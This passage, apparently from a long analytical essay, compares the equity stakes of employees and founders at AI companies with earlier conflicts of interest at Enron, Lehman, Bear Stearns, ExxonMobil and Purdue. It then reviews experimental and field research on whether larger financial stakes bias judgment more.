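The best evidence about the scientists as a group is a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. The industry may have chosen scientists who already agreed with it, so the payments did not necessarily change anyone's mind. But they helped a minority view reach readers who often did not know who was paying.

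### Executives who vouched for their own companies

Enron's senior managers had far more to gain from its accounts than its auditor did. Mary Schmitt, who worked for Congress's tax committee, gave the total in *Testimony of Mary Schmitt*. The company's 200 highest-paid employees received $1.4 billion in 2000. BBC News gives the earlier years:

| Year | Pay of the 200 highest-paid | Average |
|---|---|---|
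| 1998 | $193 million | $1.0 million |
| 1999 | $401 million | $2.0 million |
| 2000 | $1.4 billion | $7.0 million |

The pay of the chairman, Kenneth Lay, rose from $15 million to $168 million over these years, and that of Jeffrey Skilling, who became chief executive in 2001, rose from $12 million to $139 million. Together they received 22% of the total for 2000. The other 198 managers received an average of about $5.5 million each, so they also had a strong interest in the share price.

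BBC News attributes most of the increase to stock options, which rose from $60 million to $1 billion, and thinks this explains why Enron was so desperate to lift its share price. The explanation is plausible, but the figures can't prove it, because the executives would have gained just as much from the same rise in the share price if they had believed everything they told investors.

The criminal trial is stronger evidence. In May 2006 a jury convicted Lay and Skilling of fraud and conspiracy for misleading people about Enron's condition. Lay died before the judge could sentence him, which cancelled his conviction under American law. Skilling spent about 12 years in custody.

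Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, had a more direct conflict because he ran partnerships that traded with his employer. The board's inquiry found that he made at least $30 million from them. His associate Michael Kopper made at least $10 million, and four others made up to $1 million each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Fastow and Kopper both pleaded guilty.

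The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers are harder to classify. Both failed in 2008 after investing heavily in risky mortgages, and shareholders who had held on since 2000 lost most of their money. The banks' chief executives also had large losses on paper. James Cayne of Bear Stearns received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their 2007 peak, and Richard Fuld of Lehman lost $931 million. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the risks, since nobody would knowingly gamble away so much of his own money.

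Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked what the five top executives at each bank had taken out before the end. All figures are in millions of January 2009 dollars, and salaries are excluded:

| 2000–2008 | Cayne | Other four at Bear Stearns | Fuld | Other four at Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $88 | $239 | $62 | $102 |
| Share sales | $289 | $817 | $461 | $389 |
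| Left after the collapse | $12 | $17 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $388 | $1,074 | $523 | $492 |
| Holdings at the start | $360 | $438 | $301 | $300 |
| Gain | $28 | $636 | $222 | $191 |

The Bear Stearns team took out about $1.46 billion and the Lehman team $1.01 billion. Both teams gained a lot even after subtracting the value of what they owned at the start. The true gains were probably larger, because Bebchuk and his colleagues counted pay as zero where figures were missing and valued the starting holdings of three Lehman executives at later, higher prices.

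The team totals combine executives with very different results. Cayne gained only $28 million, or 8% of what he started with, over nine years in which he also received bonuses and new shares. He might have done better by selling everything in 2000 and buying government bonds. He kept more than twice as many shares as he sold, while three of his colleagues together sold nearly five times as many as they kept. The argument that executives profited from a failing bank fits those colleagues much better than him.

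Both banks made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. This did little to focus long-serving managers on the long term, because another year's shares became sellable every year, which gave them a reason to care about the current price. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewarded short-term gains even when they raised the risk of a later disaster. The banks also took back none of the cash bonuses, although the record profits that had justified them largely disappeared.

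Bebchuk and colleagues say that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but not that the incentive changed any decision. On that evidence alone, the two banks don't meet the first condition. The case against Lehman is somewhat stronger, because a court-appointed examiner reported in 2010 that there was enough evidence to sue Fuld over an accounting device that had temporarily removed about $50 billion from the bank's balance sheet. No court ruled on whether he was liable.

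In their 2011 study *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz looked at the chief executives of nearly 100 American banks. They found that the executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and lost an average of roughly $30 million on those shares. The median loss was about $5 million, so a few very large losses raised the average. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely tied to shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggested that they did worse.

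Bankers who held on to falling shares presumably did not expect the fall, which makes deliberate deception less likely than it was with the two stock analysts. They may have made the same honest mistake as most outsiders, and years of large bonuses may also have made the danger easier to overlook. American and European regulators tightened the rules on bankers' pay anyway. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) observed that these reforms rested on the assumption that pay had led to excessive risk-taking.

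The court record on tobacco covers the companies in much more detail than any executive's personal gain. The government sued the companies, and Kessler's ruling did not order any executive to pay. There is no figure for how much an individual gained from denying that cigarettes were dangerous. The largest well-known payment is the roughly $53 million that F. Ross Johnson received when he left RJR Nabisco, the owner of R.J. Reynolds, in 1989. He received it because he lost his job in a takeover, and presumably would have received it whatever he had said about smoking.

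Jeffrey Wigand earned about $300,000 a year as head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, which dismissed him in 1993. When he later told the public that the company had manipulated the effects of nicotine, he was earning about $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher, and he risked his severance benefits by speaking.

Lee Raymond, who led the oil company Exxon and then ExxonMobil from 1993 to 2005, had far more at stake. He publicly doubted that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet, and in 1997 he told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than 20 years earlier. When he retired, the press valued his package at nearly $400 million, including a pension of about $98 million. Company stock and options made up most of the rest. The New York Times put his total pay over those 13 years at $686 million.

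Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's documents on climate change in a peer-reviewed 2017 study. About 80% of the internal documents they assessed acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but only 12% of the company's newspaper advertisements on the subject did, and 81% expressed doubt. They studied the company's statements, not Raymond's private beliefs. He may have sincerely disagreed with his own scientists, and nobody has shown whether his pay affected his views.

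ExxonMobil made its executives wait unusually long for much of their stock. When Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, left to become secretary of state in 2017, he owned more than 600,000 shares, worth about $55 million, and was due over two million more, worth about $180 million, in the following ten years. Even a ten-year wait gives an executive little reason to worry about climate change, because most of the harm will come later and to other people.

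### Owners who could take the money out

The Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, received the largest sums in any of these cases. Purdue made the painkiller OxyContin, and several family members sat on Purdue's board. They and their managers had to judge how addictive the drug was and how hard to promote it to doctors.

In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three more federal crimes in 2020, including conspiracies to pay illegal kickbacks. Prosecutors did not charge any of the Sacklers, who have denied wrongdoing.

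The Sackler family withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue in the decade before it went bankrupt in 2019. In its 2024 decision rejecting an earlier settlement, the Supreme Court majority linked these withdrawals to the family's fear of lawsuits after the first guilty plea. The Sacklers controlled the board that approved the payments, so they could take their gains without waiting for a share sale or the end of a lock-up.

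Under the final settlement, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025, the family will pay up to $7 billion and Purdue about $900 million. The family's payments begin with $1.5 billion and continue for 15 years. Discounted at 5% a year, they would be worth somewhat more than $5 billion at the start. The family has said that about half of the $11 billion went to taxes, so the settlement could take most of what remained. The family may still keep much of what it earned by investing the money, along with wealth from earlier years.

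There is no reliable figure for how much each family member received. The money went largely to trusts and companies belonging to two branches of the family, including relatives who never served on the board, so dividing $11 billion by the number of directors would overstate what each director received.

The record is clearer for three of Purdue's executives, who pleaded guilty in 2007 to a lesser offence that did not require proof they knew of the deception. The president, Michael Friedman, agreed to pay $19 million, the chief lawyer, Howard Udell, $8 million, and the former medical director, Paul Goldenheim, $7.5 million. These penalties don't measure what the three men gained, but they suggest that Purdue's managers gained hundreds of times less than its owners.

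### Employees below the top

Mid-level staff appear in these records much less often than their bosses, because regulators and companies rarely publish their pay. The best figures are for Purdue's sales force. Art Van Zee, a doctor who studied the marketing of OxyContin, reported in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2009 that the average sales representative earned a $55,000 salary and a $71,500 bonus in 2001. Bonuses ranged from $15,000 to almost $240,000.

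More than half of an average representative's pay therefore depended on sales. The courts' findings about misleading claims concern Purdue, not individual representatives, many of whom may have believed what the company taught them about the drug. They had a strong reason to believe it even without a fortune at stake, because doubts about OxyContin could have cost them more than half their income.

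At Enron, two of the employees who profited from Fastow's partnerships each put in about $5,800 and received about $1 million within a few months. According to the Levin Center, Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs, $2 billion in pension savings and $1.2 billion in retirement funds. The lost savings average $128,000 per employee, although the losses were very uneven and no list shows them person by person. Many employees had put their retirement savings into Enron stock, which fell from $90 in August 2000 to 26 cents in November 2001.

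These employees had a large share of their wealth in the company, as many AI researchers do, but most had no way of knowing that its accounts were false. Those who noticed problems had to take them to people with much more to lose. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jeffrey McMahon, then Enron's treasurer, went to Skilling in March 2000 with "serious concerns" about Fastow's partnerships. McMahon moved to another job soon afterwards, and the partnerships continued.

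A junior analyst at Merrill Lynch also objected while Blodget's team was preparing its first rating of GoTo.com. The analyst told Blodget that there was no reason to own the stock and that ordinary savers were losing their retirement money to keep the company's management happy. The analyst also called the claim that the team was independent of the bankers "a big lie". Research managers wanted to rate the stock neutral for the coming year and "accumulate", one step below "buy", for the longer term. A banker preferred "buy" for the longer term, and Merrill Lynch published that rating in January 2001. The regulators did not say what the junior analyst earned.

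## How do the AI stakes compare with the earlier ones on a common scale?

The analysts, bankers and drug company owners received their money when a dollar bought more than it does now. A price index can correct for that, but not for the fact that some of the figures are a single year's pay and others are fortunes built over decades.

This section adjusts for inflation with the CPI-U, which tracks the prices that urban American households pay. The US Inflation Calculator lists an average of 172.2 for 2000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) lists 337.5 for October 2026. A dollar in 2000 therefore bought about as much as $1.96 did in late 2026.

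Median household income provides a second scale, relating each sum to what an ordinary family earned at the time. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) puts the 2025 median at $87,460. That figure is also used here for 2026, whose median is not yet available. The median for 2000 was about $42,000.

The average pay of Enron's 200 highest-paid people in 2000, $7.0 million, converts like this:

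$7.0 million × 337.5 ÷ 172.2 = $13.7 million in 2026 dollars

$7.0 million ÷ $42,000 = 167 years of median household income

The same steps give the rest of the table:

| Person or group | Original sum | 2026 dollars | Years of median household income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holdings on paper** | | | |
| Elon Musk's SpaceX shares, 2026 IPO price | $643bn | $643bn | 7.4 million |
| Greg Brockman's OpenAI stake, November 2026 | $44bn | $44bn | 503,000 |
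| Tom Brown's Anthropic shares, IPO price | $20.3bn | $20.3bn | 232,000 |
| James Cayne's Bear Stearns shares, 2007 peak | $963m | $1.57bn | 19,200 |
| Average Anthropic employee, IPO price | $44m | $44m | 503 |
| Median Anthropic employee, from Hill's estimates | $10m | $10m | 114 |
| **Money received over several years** | | | |
| Sackler family, decade to 2019 | $11bn | $15.7bn | 205,000 |
| Richard Fuld of Lehman, 2000–2008 | $523m | $836m | 10,400 |
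| Jack Grubman, 1999–2002 | $67.5m | $132m | 1,610 |
| Tobacco industry's 13 scientists, average, early 1990s | $12,000 | $29,000 | 0.4 |
| **One year's pay** | | | |
| Kenneth Lay of Enron, 2000 | $168m | $329m | 4,000 |
| Matt Deitke of Meta, reported yearly average | $62.5m | $65.5m | 715 |
| Jack Grubman, 2000 | $20.2m | $39.6m | 481 |
| Enron's 200 highest-paid, average, 2000 | $7.0m | $13.7m | 167 |
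| OpenAI's average stock-based compensation, 2025 | $1.5m | $1.6m | 17 |
| Purdue sales representative's average bonus, 2001 | $71,500 | $136,000 | 1.7 |

The table uses prices and incomes from the middle of the period for money that arrived over several years, except for Fuld's total, which was already in January 2009 dollars. The two scales rank people in almost the same order because median household income has risen only about 6% faster than prices since 2000.

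### Which rows are comparable?

Comparisons within one part of the table are mostly sound. Brockman, Brown and Cayne all held shares in companies they helped to run, and all three figures are market values before tax. Grubman's and Lay's pay for 2000 can also be compared directly. Deitke's yearly figure is less reliable because it comes from press reports.

Comparing a year's pay with an equity stake needs more care. Grubman's pay for 2000 was about four times the median Anthropic employee's whole stake. But that stake is mostly a four-year award, so it amounts to about $2.5 million a year, and Grubman earned 16 times as much. Grubman had to earn his bonus again each year, though, while the Anthropic employee's shares can keep rising in value without any new award.

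OpenAI's $1.5 million and Enron's $7.0 million are both yearly figures, but OpenAI's counts equity at its value on the day of the grant, while Enron's includes large gains on older options. The Sackler figure covers a whole family, so any one relative would rank lower in the table.

### Five comparisons

Brockman's stake is worth 28 times as much as Cayne's shares were at their peak, and nearly three times what the entire Sackler family withdrew from Purdue. Even Brown's stake, valued at the lower IPO price, exceeds the Sackler total. No individual in the cases that ended in findings of misconduct is known to have had nearly as much at stake as the founders of Anthropic or OpenAI.

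*The typical employee's stake.* The only good historical figure for ordinary staff is the Purdue bonus. A Purdue sales representative earning the average bonus would have needed 73 years to collect $10 million in today's money. This compares a yearly payment with an accumulated holding, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

Hill estimates that up to 2,800 people at Anthropic have stakes above $10 million. Enron's top 200, excluding Lay and Skilling, averaged $10.8 million in 2000 (in 2026 dollars), so probably fewer than 200 people there passed $10 million that year. The published figures for Bear Stearns and Lehman cover only ten executives. Others at these companies may have built up $10 million over a longer time, but there is no count of them.

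Having most of one's wealth in a single company is not new. Cayne probably had about three-quarters of his wealth in Bear Stearns at the 2007 peak, if his only other money was what he had taken out since 2000. An Anthropic co-founder who sold $280 million of a $20 billion holding, and owned little else, would still have nearly 99% of their wealth in Anthropic. Many Enron employees had most of their retirement savings in Enron stock, though the sums were small. Grubman is the exception, because his bank paid him largely in cash, which he could have invested anywhere.

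In the older cases, a person's own judgment often affected the money at stake more directly. Grubman could protect the fees from a client by leaving one word in a report unchanged. If he received his usual percentage of the fees from Focal Communications, that client accounted for about $1.3 million of his pay in 2026 dollars. An average Anthropic employee whose objection made a costly delay one percentage point more likely would have an expected loss of $130,000, a tenth as much.

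An employee who decides whether a model passes a danger test is closer to the position of Grubman or Enron's auditor, because a single report can delay a release. The co-founders have even more influence. Mowshowitz concludes from the IPO filing that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Sacklers are the closest earlier match to the co-founders, because they owned Purdue and controlled its board.

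### Google in 2004 and Facebook in 2012

The older cases are in the comparison because someone's judgment had failed, or people suspected it had. Comparing AI companies only with these cases would make any large stake look sinister. Google and Facebook also made many employees rich when they went public, and their staff were not then deciding whether a product might cause a catastrophe.

All the sums in this table are in 2026 dollars:

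| | Google, 2004 | Facebook, 2012 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest founder's stake | about $5.8bn | $30.3bn | $20.3bn |
| Employees | 3,021 | 3,500 | 5,300 |
| Median employee's stake | uncertain, perhaps $1m–2m | below $1.5m | about $10m |
| People above $10m | fewer than 1,000, three years later | about 400 | up to 2,800 |

Fortune (2014) reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were together worth $6.5 billion at the $85 IPO price. Fortune's figure of 3,021 employees matches Google's headcount at the end of 2004, so the company had fewer employees at its August IPO.

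A later estimate casts doubt on some press accounts that the IPO made most of Google's staff millionaires. Deseret News (2007) reported that about 1,000 people each had more than $5 million of Google shares, but noted that nobody kept an official count. The share price had risen to about $660 by then, so $5 million of stock in 2007 had been worth about $640,000 at the IPO. Most of the staff could have been millionaires in 2004 only if many had sold a large part of their shares by 2007. Some did, including Bonnie Brown, whom Google hired as a masseuse in 1999 for $450 a week plus options. She cashed in most of her options and retired after five years.

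$5 million in 2007 is about $8 million in today's money. If the 1,000 people above that amount had all joined Google by the end of 2004, they would have made up a third of its workforce at the time. If Hill's estimate is right, more than half of Anthropic's staff had at least $10 million on the day of its IPO.

The count for Facebook is more detailed. The research firm WealthInsight estimated that the IPO had created 996 millionaires among past and current employees, according to Private Banker International. Of these, 174 had more than $30 million and 312 had between $5 million and $30 million. WealthInsight used a price of $32 a share rather than the IPO price of $38, so its count is somewhat low for the day of the IPO. IBTimes UK's *Facebook IPO* reported a similar figure, a rumour of more than 1,000 millionaires among 3,500 staff. Neither outlet had access to individual holdings.

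Even if all 996 still worked at Facebook, they would have been only 28% of the staff, so the median employee had less than $1 million (about $1.5 million in 2026 dollars). Ten million dollars today is equivalent to $6.8 million in 2012, and between 174 and 486 people had more than that. Smaller fortunes are more common than larger ones, so a reasonable guess is about 400, equal to roughly a ninth of the workforce.

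Facebook looks much more like Anthropic at the very top. The 174 richest people in WealthInsight's figures averaged more than $227 million. That group probably includes Mark Zuckerberg and his co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Zuckerberg sold $1.5 billion of shares in the IPO and kept $19.14 billion, while Moskovitz kept $4.8 billion (Primack, 2012, *Facebook IPO*). Without these two, the average falls to about $112 million, or $165 million today. The richest 598 people at Anthropic averaged perhaps $267 million at the IPO price. The companies differ more in the middle of the staff, where a typical Anthropic employee has at least seven times as much as a typical Facebook employee had.

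There is no known finding that the engineers who became rich in these two IPOs slanted their professional opinions to protect the share price. Great wealth among the staff is an ordinary result of owning part of a company that grows very fast, and is not by itself a sign that anyone has behaved badly. Some Google employees treated interest in the money as bad manners. An engineer told Deseret News that checking the stock price "isn't considered 'Googley'", although others admitted that the subject was hard to avoid at the espresso machine.

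These cases cannot show that large stakes are harmless, because the staff did not face the same conflict. A Google engineer in 2004 had no reason to think that an honest report about the search engine might halt the company's main product. Facebook employees later faced a somewhat similar situation. Frances Haugen, a former employee, made public in 2021 internal research which had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The researchers presumably held company stock, as most of Facebook's technical staff did, and they still recorded the unwelcome result, though what senior managers did with it is more disputed.

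### Are the AI stakes unprecedented?

The claim is probably right for ordinary employees. If Hill's estimates are roughly correct, half of a workforce of more than 5,000 had stakes above $10 million on the first day of trading, and most of them had been at the company for less than two years. In 2007, three of Google's senior vice presidents together held $160 million in Google stock and options, an average of $87 million each in today's money. Hill counted 598 people at Anthropic, besides the co-founders, with more than that. Fore notes that this is more than the number of people with $100 million who live in London, Paris or Los Angeles.

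The claim is weaker if it refers only to the number of millionaires. By a common estimate, Microsoft had created about 10,000 by 2000, when a million dollars bought nearly twice as much as today. Hiive's estimate for SpaceX's IPO was 4,400. Both companies had far more employees than Anthropic, so a smaller fraction of their employees became rich. Cameron reports that David Trainer, an investment analyst who warned against buying the shares, wrote that Anthropic's IPO could create more billionaires than any other securities offering in history. Without a list of individual holdings, nobody can check this for anyone other than the seven co-founders.

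OpenAI's record average for stock-based compensation also suggests unusually broad wealth, even after allowing for the differences in accounting.

The claim mostly fails for owners. Zuckerberg's stake in 2012 was about 50% larger, after inflation, than any Anthropic co-founder's at the IPO price. He also held about a fifth of Facebook, while each Anthropic co-founder holds 1.4% of Anthropic. Brockman's stake exceeds Zuckerberg's, but John D. Rockefeller, who built the oil company Standard Oil, is much harder to surpass.

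On 29 September 1916, newspapers reported that a rise in Standard Oil's share price had probably made Rockefeller the first American billionaire, according to CBS News' *Rockefeller became the first billionaire over a century ago*. Adjusted for inflation, that billion is only $31 billion today. But the American economy then produced about $50 billion a year, so his fortune equalled about 2% of it. This matches the figure in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026), which reports a comparison Dario Amodei made.

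Other sources give a slightly lower percentage. Argaam's *Elon Musk now richer than Rockefeller* (2025) cites calculations by Harvard Business School that put Rockefeller's wealth in 1937 at $1.4 billion, or 1.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). He had given most of his money to his son and to charity by then, so that figure describes the family's fortune better than his own. Mahoning Matters' *Elon Musk's bold $10 trillion goal* dates the 1.5% to 1913 instead. It also gives a projected American GDP of $32.4 trillion for 2026, which allows a direct comparison:

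| Fortune | 2026 dollars | Share of US GDP in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, 1916 | $31bn | about 2% |
| Rockefeller, 1937 | $33bn | 1.5% |
| Anthropic co-founder with 240 million shares, 3 December 2026 | $29bn | 0.09% |
| Brockman's OpenAI stake, November 2026 | $44bn | 0.14% |
| All of Anthropic's co-founders and staff, 3 December 2026 | about $545bn | 1.7% |
| Musk's SpaceX shares, June 2026 IPO price | $643bn | 2.0% |
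| Musk's whole fortune, November 2026 | $900bn | 2.8% |

An Anthropic co-founder has about as much buying power as Rockefeller had. But Rockefeller's fortune was more than 20 times as large as a share of the economy, and by that measure everyone at Anthropic combined holds slightly less than he did in 1916.

Musk is the only AI company owner who has passed Rockefeller on both measures, but most of his fortune does not come from AI. AI made up a fifth of SpaceX's valuation when it merged with xAI. A fifth of his SpaceX shares at the IPO price would be worth $129 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, which is still several times Brockman's stake.

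The choice of measure has confused even specialists. In a 2025 essay for the Stone Center, a research institute on inequality, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that Rockefeller was probably richer than Musk after adjusting for inflation. That is wrong by a factor of about ten if the adjustment uses the consumer price index, and makes sense only if it also accounts for economic growth. In 2026 Krugman compared the wealth of the richest Americans with total wealth and with GDP, and found it much more concentrated at the very top than in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of railway and oil fortunes. His figures predate SpaceX's IPO.

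A fortune's share of GDP helps show how much influence it can buy, because it measures what one person could spend on politics, newspapers or whole industries relative to everyone else, but it is a poor guide to how tempting the money is. An engineer deciding whether to object to a release is more likely to compare her stake with house prices or her parents' earnings. By that standard, 114 years of an ordinary household's income is a great deal, even though it is a negligible part of the American economy.

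## Does a larger stake distort judgment more?

The stakes at AI companies are much larger than most earlier ones, but this matters for judgment only if bias grows with the amount of money. If $100 biases people nearly as much as $10 million does, halving everyone's equity would do little to reduce bias. Economists and psychologists have studied the question in experiments since the 1990s, mostly with sums no larger than the price of a dinner.

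### Taking a side is enough

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 98 business students settle a lawsuit in pairs. One student in each pair was suing the other for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than the defendants.

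The researchers asked some of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The average gap between their guesses was $4,676, too small to distinguish from chance. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier research, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

The students were playing for marks in a negotiation class, so the bias can arise without a large financial stake. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to how selectively people evaluate evidence. They also found biased ideas of fairness among experienced negotiators in a study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards.

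Auditors are a closer match for AI staff, because their job is to give an impartial opinion on a company that may be paying them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of America's four largest firms. Auditors asked to imagine that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those asked to imagine that an outside investor had. The difference was modest and the cases were hypothetical, but these auditors had good reason to be careful, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts.

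An auditor might approve doubtful accounts to please a client while privately knowing better. To find out whether private opinions shift too, the same researchers recruited 112 members of the public, most of them in their twenties. Half of them advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising publicly, they gave the experimenter a confidential estimate of the company's value, and earned $3 if it was close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

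The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. By contrast, emails from the stock analysts Grubman and Blodget show that they sometimes knew their published ratings were wrong.

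Some of the advisers received a flat $9 regardless of the sale price, and they were biased too. An AI company that stopped paying its staff in equity could therefore still have employees who interpret the evidence in its favor. Sam Altman's lack of OpenAI shares removes one source of bias from his judgment, but he has been on OpenAI's side since 2015, and that allegiance could also bias him.

### Experiments that changed the size of the stake

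The study of advisers also compared three ways of paying them. Some received the flat fee, some gained or lost 50 cents for every $1 million on the sale price, and some hoped for up to $10 of future business from their client. The payment scheme made no significant difference to their private estimates. But each scheme had fewer than 20 advisers, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

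Money had a clearer effect on what the advisers told their clients. About 28% of those on a flat fee urged the client to take a more extreme position, compared with 34% of those paid by results and 56% of those hoping for future business (each figure combines two of the published percentages). So a financial interest might change what people say more than what they believe.

Two other studies varied the amount of money directly. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "bakers" earned more if it turned out low. Both groups could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, excluding 13 students who admitted shading their answers.

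Mayraz's theory of why this happens makes a simple prediction about the size of the bias:

Bias = optimism × stake × uncertainty.

Optimism is a number that varies from person to person, and uncertainty is the variance of the person's honest forecast. In a competing theory by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, people choose comforting beliefs but limit them when mistakes would be harmful, so the bias is the same product divided by the harm a mistake would do. Under both theories, doubling the stake doubles the bias.

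In most sessions, students received £1 for every £1,000 of imaginary profit, but 26 students received only 50p. The gap between farmers and bakers was £495 with the full stake and £260 with half the stake. The half-stake group was too small for Mayraz to rule out the same bias at both stakes, although the results appear to closely fit the idea that a larger stake distorts judgment more.

The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the accuracy bonuses differed. Everyone with half the stake could earn up to £1 for accuracy, while most of those with the full stake could earn £2 or £5, and the people with larger bonuses happened to be more biased. Removing them leaves 44 students with the full stake and the £1 bonus. The published averages imply a gap of about £320 for these students, not much more than £260.

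Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online with 181 people and found the opposite of wishful thinking. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did, though farmers who liked taking risks were optimistic. The paper describes payments for taking part and for accuracy but none for the imaginary profits, so participants may have had no real money depending on whether the price was high or low. In a separate experiment, cattle producers predicting bull prices were optimistic, but the optimism disappeared when they received more information about each animal.

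The largest test, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In most of them, participants saw a pattern for a moment and had to say, for example, whether it tilted left or right. One of the two kinds of pattern meant a possible loss of money or, in the first experiment, a mild electric shock. Participants' answers did not affect whether this happened, so calling a threatening pattern harmless could only lose them the reward for a correct answer. Even so, across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones.

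In one experiment, 221 people faced a loss of either 10p or £5. The table sets this beside the two other tests:

| Study | Smaller stake | Larger stake | Bias with the smaller stake | Bias with the larger stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayraz | 50p per £1,000 of profit | £1 per £1,000 | £260 | £495, or about £320 with the same accuracy bonus |
| Engelmann and colleagues | 10p loss | £5 loss | about 15 percentage points | about 18 percentage points |
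| Moore and colleagues | Flat fee | 50 cents per $1 million | Present | No significant difference |

A loss 50 times as large made people report more anxiety but raised the bias by only about 2.7 percentage points. That rise could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a fall of one point to a rise of about six, but not with bias that doubles whenever the stake does. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves without effort up to a limit, which depends on how clear the evidence is, and can't do so at all beyond it.

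At least one experiment did find more bias with a larger reward. In that 2010 study by Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec, which Mayraz cites, people predicted a pattern before they saw it and then identified it. But Engelmann and colleagues point out that people may have stuck to their first guess, and that the bias also appeared when the reward for it was muted.

### What matters besides the sum

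The clarity of the evidence had a more reliable effect than the size of the stake. In Mayraz's experiment, the gap between farmers and bakers was £635 for the charts that left students least certain and £269 for the others. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking about harder patterns in all four experiments that tested this. Evidence about whether a future AI system will be dangerous is especially hard to interpret, and experts who have studied it for years still disagree widely. AI staff therefore have plenty of room to believe what suits them, whether their stake is large or small.

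In most tasks, people tried harder but were just as biased when Mayraz raised the bonus for accuracy fivefold and Engelmann's team raised theirs up to 200-fold. The exception was a task in which participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether a screen of 100 dots contained more blue or more red. Those who said they always counted the dots showed no significant bias and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. For an AI company, this might suggest that a test with a clear pass mark protects judgment better than asking people to be objective.

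People may also be more biased when they think of the money as already theirs. Engelmann and colleagues gave 600 people the same gamble, but described it to half of them as possible losses from £16 and to the other half as possible gains from nothing. The first group showed an optimistic bias of about 14 points, while the second was slightly pessimistic. If equity works the same way, an employee who thinks of $10 million in equity as already hers would be more prone to wishful thinking than a recruit who still hopes to earn it.

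Individuals also differed a great deal. People who were biased in one half of an experiment tended to be biased in the other half too, and some participants consistently leaned towards the bad news. Two colleagues with the same stake could therefore react to it quite differently.

### Doctors, drug trials and bankers' houses

Field studies involve real careers and larger sums, but nobody assigned the money at random. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues matched the prescriptions that about 280,000 American doctors wrote for Medicare patients with records of drug companies' payments to doctors. The companies were promoting four brand-name drugs, and 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

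Doctors who had accepted a single meal were more likely to choose the promoted drug over its alternatives. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% higher for two blood-pressure drugs, and more than twice as high for an antidepressant. Doctors who had accepted more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the promoted drugs even more often.

The study is better evidence that small gifts are correlated with biased decisions than that they cause them, although the pattern looks like an effect that starts small and then rises. Sales representatives probably focus more on doctors who already like their product. Lunch also usually comes with a sales pitch, so a doctor might change her prescriptions because the pitch persuaded her rather than because she felt grateful for the meal.

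The Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, updated in 2017, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those funded by other sources. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard measures of research quality did not explain the gap.

Even if its scientists are honest and judge their results correctly, a drug company can make the published evidence favour its drug by testing it against a weak rival or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Similarly, an AI company could produce reassuring safety research by choosing which risks to study. The review compares sources of funding, not amounts, so it can't show whether more funding produces more bias.

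In a 2014 paper, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong used home purchases and sales to check what financiers believed before the crash of 2008. They compared 400 mid-level managers who worked with securitised mortgages, the bundles of home loans at the centre of the crisis, with 400 lawyers and 400 stock analysts who did not follow the housing market. If the managers had known that house prices were about to fall, they should have sold their own houses or at least put off buying larger ones.

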